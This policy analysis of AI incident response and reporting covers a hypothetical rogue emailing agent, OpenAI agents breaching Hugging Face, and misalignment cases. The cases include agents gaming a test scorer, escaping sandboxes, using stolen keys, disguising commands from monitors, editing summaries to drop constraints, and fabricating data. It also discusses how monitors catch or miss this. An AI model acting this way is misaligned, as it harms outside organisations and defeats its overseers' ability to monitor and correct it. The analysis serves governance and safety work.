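To see what fixed deadlines add, suppose a developer lets agents work overnight on research tasks but forbids them to contact anyone outside the company. At 02:10 on a Monday, one agent starts emailing staff at a small software firm every three minutes, asking for a login to the firm's data. The monitoring software raises an alert at 02:14, and the engineer on call answers it at 02:24.

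In one version of the story, the developer has published this plan:

> If one of our agents contacts outsiders when its task does not call for it, we treat that as an incident, whatever the cause. An engineer answers each alert within 15 minutes and may stop any agent without approval. Within an hour of the alert, we pause agents that use the same model on similar tasks. Within four hours, we notify everyone the agent contacted, even if we are still investigating. We restart the agents only after the head of security confirms that our controls would now catch the same behaviour.

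In the other version, the developer has published only this: "We investigate potential incidents promptly, escalate them as appropriate and notify affected parties where advisable."

| | Fixed deadlines | "As appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer answers the alert | 02:24 | 02:24 |
| Engineer stops the agent | 02:30 | 08:40 |
| Messages the agent has sent | 7 | 130 |
| Developer pauses similar agents | 03:05 | 11:00 |
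| Firm hears from the developer | 06:05 on Monday | 16:00 on Wednesday |

Because the deadlines are fixed, the engineer doesn't have to decide whether the emails are serious enough to act on. She stops the agent six minutes after answering the alert, saves its records and pauses the similar agents. At 06:05 she calls the firm's emergency number and sends the text and time of each message. The firm deletes all seven before its staff arrive.

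Under the vague plan, the same engineer isn't sure whether a few emails count as an incident, or whether she may stop a run that has been going for nine days. She writes to her manager, who is asleep. He reads the message at 07:50 and calls a meeting. At 08:20, an employee at the firm replies to the agent with a password, and the agent has 20 minutes to use it before someone stops the run. The developer's lawyers then discuss whether telling the firm is "advisable". The firm hears almost 56 hours after the password was exposed.

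The developer's staff followed the vague plan: they investigated, escalated and notified, and an outsider would struggle to show that any step was late. Under the detailed plan, anyone with the timeline could see that calling the firm at 06:20 was a breach.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vague plan, because a confident engineer might have stopped the agent at 02:30 without written permission. Fixed deadlines also have drawbacks. A company that must notify someone within four hours will sometimes send a wrong or incomplete account, or raise a false alarm. Nelson and colleagues' advice to set times for both an initial notification and regular updates helps, because the first call can then be short and tentative.

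When a response deadline starts matters as much as its length. The detailed plan counts its four hours from the alert, so if the monitoring software had missed the emails, the deadline would not have started until someone noticed them. The gap between a breach and its notification can be long. By Parnes's account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents' breaches in 2026. Victims may not notice a breach either. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached after its own incidents, two had not detected the activity, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A developer can't promise to detect everything, but it can publish how often staff search old logs for incidents that the monitoring missed.

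Even on the good night, stopping the agent depended on a person being awake. The agent sent seven messages in 20 minutes, which is slow for software. At one message per second, it would have sent 240 before the alert at 02:14 and 1,200 before the engineer stopped it at 02:30. The agencies therefore want operators to shut down affected runs automatically. A public plan should state whether software can stop an agent automatically or a human has to do it, because no deadline for human response can make up for the lack of an automatic stop.

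### What three developers have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has about two pages on incidents. The May 2026 version, written before that summer's incidents, describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Staff triage, investigate, escalate and remediate potential incidents "as appropriate according to the procedures described in" the internal plan, which the framework doesn't include.

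Of the items in the table, the section best covers how OpenAI learns of incidents. It lists automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off the company's platform. It also mentions external reporting forms, which partly meet the need for a contact, but gives no address or response time.

OpenAI says less about the other subjects. It writes that its definitions have a "broad scope" and suit operational decisions but doesn't publish them, so a reader can't tell whether the 02:10 emails would qualify. It has a procedure for rating severity but doesn't publish the levels. It analyses whether it has a legal duty to report an incident and whether other outreach is "advisable", then reports to authorities "within the required deadlines". It sets no deadline for notifying an affected company the law doesn't cover. The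 section contains nothing on who may order a shutdown, how long OpenAI keeps evidence, what must happen before agents restart, or how often staff rehearse.

OpenAI may well have answers to all of these in its internal plan. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, it reported having escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call across several functions. These are the right elements, and publishing the thresholds would reveal little to an attacker if OpenAI described them by outcome. For example, the threshold "an agent contacts an outsider without permission" reveals nothing about the monitoring.

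When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it wrote that the document covers responses to safety incidents but gave no details. That description would fit a framework with everything in the table's public column or one with almost nothing, so customers should check the framework for severity levels and deadlines before relying on it. California could enforce any deadline in the framework.

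Google DeepMind had published the least on this subject when the Future of Life Institute looked in November 2025. The institute found no information on how the company reports serious incidents, though it listed a passage from the company's safety framework under commitments to notify governments. That finding concerns reporting, so it doesn't show that the company lacked a response plan. It also predates California's law taking effect. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, reports that the company has since published version 3.1 of its framework, with a new section on governance. The institute's result may therefore be out of date, and is worth checking against that version before repeating it.

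OpenAI's two pages probably satisfy California's law, but they may not meet New York's stricter wording, which takes effect in January 2027. A plan without severity levels, deadlines or a named role that can order a shutdown would be hard to call detailed.

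## What should a public report of an incident contain?

An incident report should explain what happened, why, whom it affected and what the company has changed, with enough evidence for outsiders to question the explanation. The best-documented case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators each published an account. Readers can check these accounts against each other, which is seldom possible after an AI incident.

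### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but most of those involved ran on a research model it had no plans to release. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure their full abilities. It had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

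The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, agents began using a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They collected access keys that other people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used some of these keys, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break into part of its production infrastructure. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to get passing scores on the exercises.

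Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public a day later.

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers only the company's own systems. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that they had found no tampering with public models or datasets. They also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. This was probably the most useful advice in any of the three accounts because it came within days.

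Hugging Face also reported a problem that other victims may face. When its staff tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on their own machines. The company did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' data or which model was behind it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted public one, but both suggestions turned out to be wrong.

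OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Its investigators had the company's logs, the agents' transcripts and the models' training records, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. Only OpenAI could describe what happened inside the company before the attack. Agents began leaving messages for each other in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

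On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals.

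OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training and found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where OpenAI stored the original, copied the original and received a positive score, so the training reinforced this behaviour.

The report doesn't explain why the staff on call thought the June run was safe to continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

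The third account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes.

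The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

The best-known figures come from METR's investigation, which found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. If the total was 20,000, about 6% did. METR also described how the agents organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted shared words for claiming a task or telling the group to stop.

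The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that the model misled them. In one case, an agent in the attack submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The federal practices published in October recommend cross-checking with models from a different family, which a later investigation could do fairly easily.

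OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top that, except where the text says otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. Readers can allow for a pressure like this only if the investigators disclose it.

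METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have access to the models and their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions, and its August report also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

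According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that count as proof of success. But from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any string obtained improperly. As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The right repair depends on which account is correct. Agents that are looking for answers might stop if the company moves the answers out of reach, but agents that are trying to fool a scorer may attack anything connected with scoring. On either account, impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

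The two reports also seem to differ on whether agents altered the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR estimates that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it found were small tests. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but neither report makes clear whether they do. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

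It is also unclear whether the agents' messages from before 6 July still exist. OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July. METR writes that, according to OpenAI, switching to a new version erased all earlier messages. Perhaps the old storage still holds them and only the new version started empty. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

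OpenAI's two accounts give different impressions of how it detected the attack. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Staff connected the two only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. The July sentence was accurate in a narrow sense, but it made OpenAI's monitoring seem better than it was.

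### Would the new monitor have caught it?

In the August report, OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The system reads the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while they work, and checks their actions. OpenAI publishes no data with this claim.

The claim is plausible because the research model was very open in its reasoning about its attempts to deceive, and more than 50 agents were using the main board within hours of its first message. But to check the claim, a reader would need to know several facts, starting with which event would have set off the alarm and which event counts as the breach.

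OpenAI's timeline gives two reasonable times for the breach. Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and agents first ran their own commands there at 16:07 that day. Agents found 14 working Hugging Face keys at 09:41 on 10 July. An alarm then would have come 19 hours before the earlier time, which contradicts the claim, or 30 hours before the later one, which supports it. An alarm at 16:01 on 8 July, when agents set up the first message board after the rebuild, would have come about two and a half days before the earlier time and three days before the later one, which supports the claim either way.

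The reader would also need to know whether OpenAI replayed the stored transcripts through the monitor or estimated the result. If staff adjusted the monitor after studying these transcripts, it would naturally do well on them. OpenAI says its retrospective reviews got better at finding this behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

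The report should also give the monitor's false alarm rate, because without it a reader can't tell a good monitor from one that flags nearly everything. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 100 would raise 200 false alarms across 20,000 agents, and a real alarm could easily get lost among them. At one in 10,000, it would raise two.

An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. OpenAI now has a rule that may matter more than the monitor, which is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

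The result may not carry over to newer models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tests of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, found that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a short paragraph. With invented details, it might read:

> On 20 August we replayed every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July through the monitor we deployed on 14 August. The monitor would have sent its first alert at 17:10 UTC on 8 July, when an agent asked another for help on the message board. We had used some of these transcripts to improve the monitor. It raised an alert in three of four older incidents that we had not used for this purpose. It also raised nine false alerts in 20,000 ordinary runs.

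METR's team had the transcripts needed for such a test, but checking OpenAI's remedies was outside its scope. An outside investigator could repeat the test if the next agreement allowed it.

### Smaller events

Most misbehaviour by AI agents doesn't end in a break-in at another company, and developers have had no common rule for when to report it. OpenAI's silence about one such case led it to write a rule. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers and reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The company later said it hadn't disclosed the posts because they weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to a Reuters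 story carried by CNA.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes OpenAI's definition of misalignment as broad, covering behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Hürriyet Daily News reports that an event can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. The wiki posts meet that threshold.

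Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including many that involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a complex case.

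The cases that matter most to outsiders can therefore take the longest to report. OpenAI could fix this by promising a short first notice by a set date and a full report later, which is roughly what it did in July and August.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them:

- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that they told it to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
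- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered its summaries to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model asked for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- A model that had worked out an answer about lake sizes uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
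- Agents that had been told to use only local files shared them through a public website.

Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm and how staff discovered the behaviour. OpenAI presented the six incidents as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but the earliest occurred in October 2025, 11 months before publication. Staff may have noticed it later. A report should give the dates of the event, its discovery and its publication, so that readers can tell whether the company was slow to find the behaviour or slow to publish it.

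OpenAI rightly warns that the reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how often models misbehave. It adds that they don't include every case it knows about, or reflect the full range or severity of incidents that the framework covers. Even the figure of 27 edited summaries would be worrying in 1,000 runs but much less so in ten million. A company that publishes 20 such reports may simply be looking harder for incidents than one that publishes two.

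Anthropic's review of its models' unintended actions found three incidents in 141,006 runs, while OpenAI's six reports don't include a total to compare their incidents against. But readers also need to know what Anthropic's runs covered, as Rep. Casar's office complained, and how many incidents the search would have missed.

A company could measure what share of incidents its search catches by hiding known cases among the runs. If it planted 50 recorded breaches and the search found 30, the search would catch about 60%, so finding three real incidents would suggest about five in total. With so few finds the estimate is rough, but it would still be more informative than the count alone.

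Neither method makes a company publish quickly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened. Companies should ideally use both methods, reporting individual cases as they arise and regularly publishing the results of a search of a defined set of runs.

### The contents of a useful report

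The 2026 cases support a list of seven items.

| Item | What to publish | The case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When the event began, when each alert came, when staff stopped it, and when they told each affected party | On 19 July an alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| Cause | What the system was trying to do, which safeguards failed, and which human decisions let it continue | OpenAI and METR differ on the motive, and OpenAI doesn't explain the decision of 27 June |
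| Parties affected | Every organisation and account involved, and what the agents reached | A week after its first notice, OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on four other services |
| Evidence kept | Which records survive, how complete they are, and whether the agents could have altered them | METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
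| Search for similar cases | Which runs staff searched, how, and how many cases they found and probably missed | Anthropic gave the number of runs, while outsiders had to bring the wiki posts to light |
| Uncertainty | What the company doesn't know, with dated corrections | Hugging Face stated that it didn't know which model had attacked it |
| Changes | What the company has finished, what it has only planned, and a deadline for each plan | OpenAI's August report has no completion dates |

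Corrections are a normal part of reporting early. On 21 July OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", and on 28 July it added a dated update explaining that it had never intended to release the model. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changing the claims silently would be a failure of public reporting, but that corrections like this one are not. A dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew at the time.

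The last row needs the most improvement. OpenAI lists its remedies under the repeated heading "Changes made", but many entries describe work in progress. For example, it "is developing" the tools that would let responders halt tests across the company. Readers can't tell which weaknesses were still unfixed when the report came out. For each change, the company could give the status, a deadline and the job title of the person responsible, and update the list as it finishes the work.

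The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025 so that governments could compare cases across countries and industries. The framework's 29 criteria include the type and severity of the harm and details of the AI system involved. Comparing the seven items with these criteria suggests two additions.

A report should rate the severity of the harm on a published scale and list what was lost. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", which doesn't help a reader compare it with the next one. More usefully, OpenAI also reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's first notice hadn't mentioned the repositories.

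A report should also identify the system and explain how it relates to products that customers use. OpenAI doesn't name the research model, which METR estimates accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and stresses that it was never meant for release. But a developer can use an internal model to generate training data for the models it sells. METR says that investigating whether OpenAI would have used this model that way was outside its scope, so customers still don't know.

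## When must an incident be reported, to whom and how fast?

California and the EU require frontier developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These duties are separate from companies' public reports and apply only to incidents that meet high thresholds. As of 30 November 2026, no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the American thresholds, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether any had met the European one.

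### What the laws count as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
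- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being hurt or any property damaged. The developer of even the most capable model would not have to tell California that its weights had been stolen unless somebody was injured as a result. Lawmakers intended this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's list of amendments to SB 53 includes narrowing some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

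Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines "serious incident" to cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that signed it.

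| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident happened, or has reason to believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
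| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three state laws, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, since 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
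| EU code: critical infrastructure disrupted | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved | Same |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code: death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is one of its main departures from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois rule. New York and Illinois both keep a 24-hour limit for imminent danger, according to summaries by PolicyRisk and Capitol News Illinois.

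California's 24-hour rule applies only when an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk. If an agent has interfered with hospital equipment but nobody has been injured yet, the developer may have no duty under this law to warn anyone.

Reports can be very short. A Californian report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals in an annual report.

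None of these laws requires a developer to notify an organisation that its agent has broken into. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments or companies in other states.

### The Hugging Face attack in California

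Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

For the categories that require harm, this is plainly right. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The category on deception is less clear. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested it against what the public knew in July:

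- Did the models deceive OpenAI? Possibly, but nothing published by then showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.
- Did it happen outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour? Arguably yes, since the exercises tested hacking in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies.
- Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? This was the hardest to satisfy, because most gains in ability raise the risk a little and the actual harm was limited.

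Evidence for the deception strengthened in August, when METR reported that agents had disguised some of their commands. The question about catastrophic risk is still open, and SB 53 doesn't define how much of an increase is "material". Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem, because the government often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until somebody investigates, and the report is supposed to give it the information to start investigating.

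A duty to report would have mattered more if the deadline had run from an earlier date. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. Counting from then, California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public more than the state's form requires. But OpenAI's responders had found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet again and three days before they got into Hugging Face. California's would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack was over. Even a report on 8 July might not have stopped the agents, since an official would have had to read it, understand it and call OpenAI within three days.

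The state has other ways to get information. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

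### The dispute in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by the AI governance think tank GovAI. Lawyers dispute whether OpenAI had to.

The first concerns the definition of a serious incident. The attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably caused no serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. But OpenAI signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline specifically for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it may have promised to report more than the Act requires.

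The second concerns tests. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, saying the rules don't apply while a model stays in its test environment but do once it gets out and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

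The exemption is probably a better fit for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Both models took part in the attack, and a court might treat them differently.

OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents filled with posts. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but did not disclose when it received the report or which article OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit a dormant wiki into the legal definition. He suggests that a narrow reading would have seemed inconsistent with OpenAI's recent promise to disclose more. The code also makes over-reporting easier, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

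The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, and Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient.

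Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI soon, though the decision could slip to January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company, although its power to fine began about three weeks after the attack.

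### The White House's demand

In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes containment. The executive branch began asking for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it failed to load. The department didn't process any of the applications.

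The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up days earlier, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that the government was still building this process in early November.

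No statute backs this demand, but a company that sells to the federal government has good reasons to comply. The demand may also gain legal force through California's SB 53, which lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking California law. Michael's process could qualify if he writes it down in enough detail.

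### How long the delays were

A reporting deadline usually limits only one part of the delay after an incident. The developer has to notice the incident, someone has to tell those affected, and eventually the public finds out. The table breaks down these delays for three cases from 2026, with the Hugging Face attack for comparison.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
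|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 6 to 11 weeks (June to August) | About a month (August to 10 September) | At most 13 days (in the press by 23 September) |
| Anthropic model sends a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police | About two months (July to late September) | Two weeks or less (notice in early October) | About a week or less (in the press by 9 October) |
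| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; nearly two months in total |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Same day | 1 day |

A 72-hour rule would have brought the notice in the Medicare case forward by most of a month. The agent read public and non-public files on the portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of old records that it had begun after Hugging Face, and told the Australian government on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of address. Parnes counted 84 days between the breach and the notice, but most of them passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

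In Philadelphia, a 72-hour rule would have saved a few days at most, because Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip. Police understandably complained about the delay, since a false report of a homicide could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. Only better monitoring or more frequent searches of old logs would have shortened the delay much. These searches can be large. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

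Google told the public about the Gemini hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An outside lab was running the test, so the lab, Google and the three companies may have learned of the hacks on different days. The state laws require the developer to report, but the developer may not be the first to know. Rules need to specify who must report in such cases.

### Early notice or accurate notice

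People affected by an incident usually want to hear about it quickly. A firm that learns within hours that an agent has one of its passwords can change the password before anyone uses it. But early information is often wrong, as were Hugging Face's first guesses about which kind of model had attacked it.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, because companies that must report a root cause before they know it will either send unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. The Forum's members have an interest in later deadlines, but writing a long report during an incident does take engineers away from stopping the agent.

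Singapore has taken the opposite position. On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand what was happening in real time. Two days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set one. He also conceded that OpenAI should have told Australia "a lot faster".

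Lehane's promise applies only once a company is "confident", so a company that takes a month to become confident can notify everyone a month late without breaking it. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by counting the deadline from when the company has reason to believe that an incident has happened, although that date can also be disputed.

Lehane added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. Reporting in stages can satisfy both. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem, followed by a thorough report. The EU code already works roughly this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that has filed its first report sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted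 that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

The first notice can then be a few lines long, as in this invented example: "One of our agents may have entered your statistics portal on 18 June. We don't yet know which files it read. Please check your access logs for that day. We will call again tomorrow at noon." If this turns out to be a false alarm, the recipient will have spent an afternoon checking logs.

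### Near misses and the danger of too many reports

Many researchers want companies to report near misses because they can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

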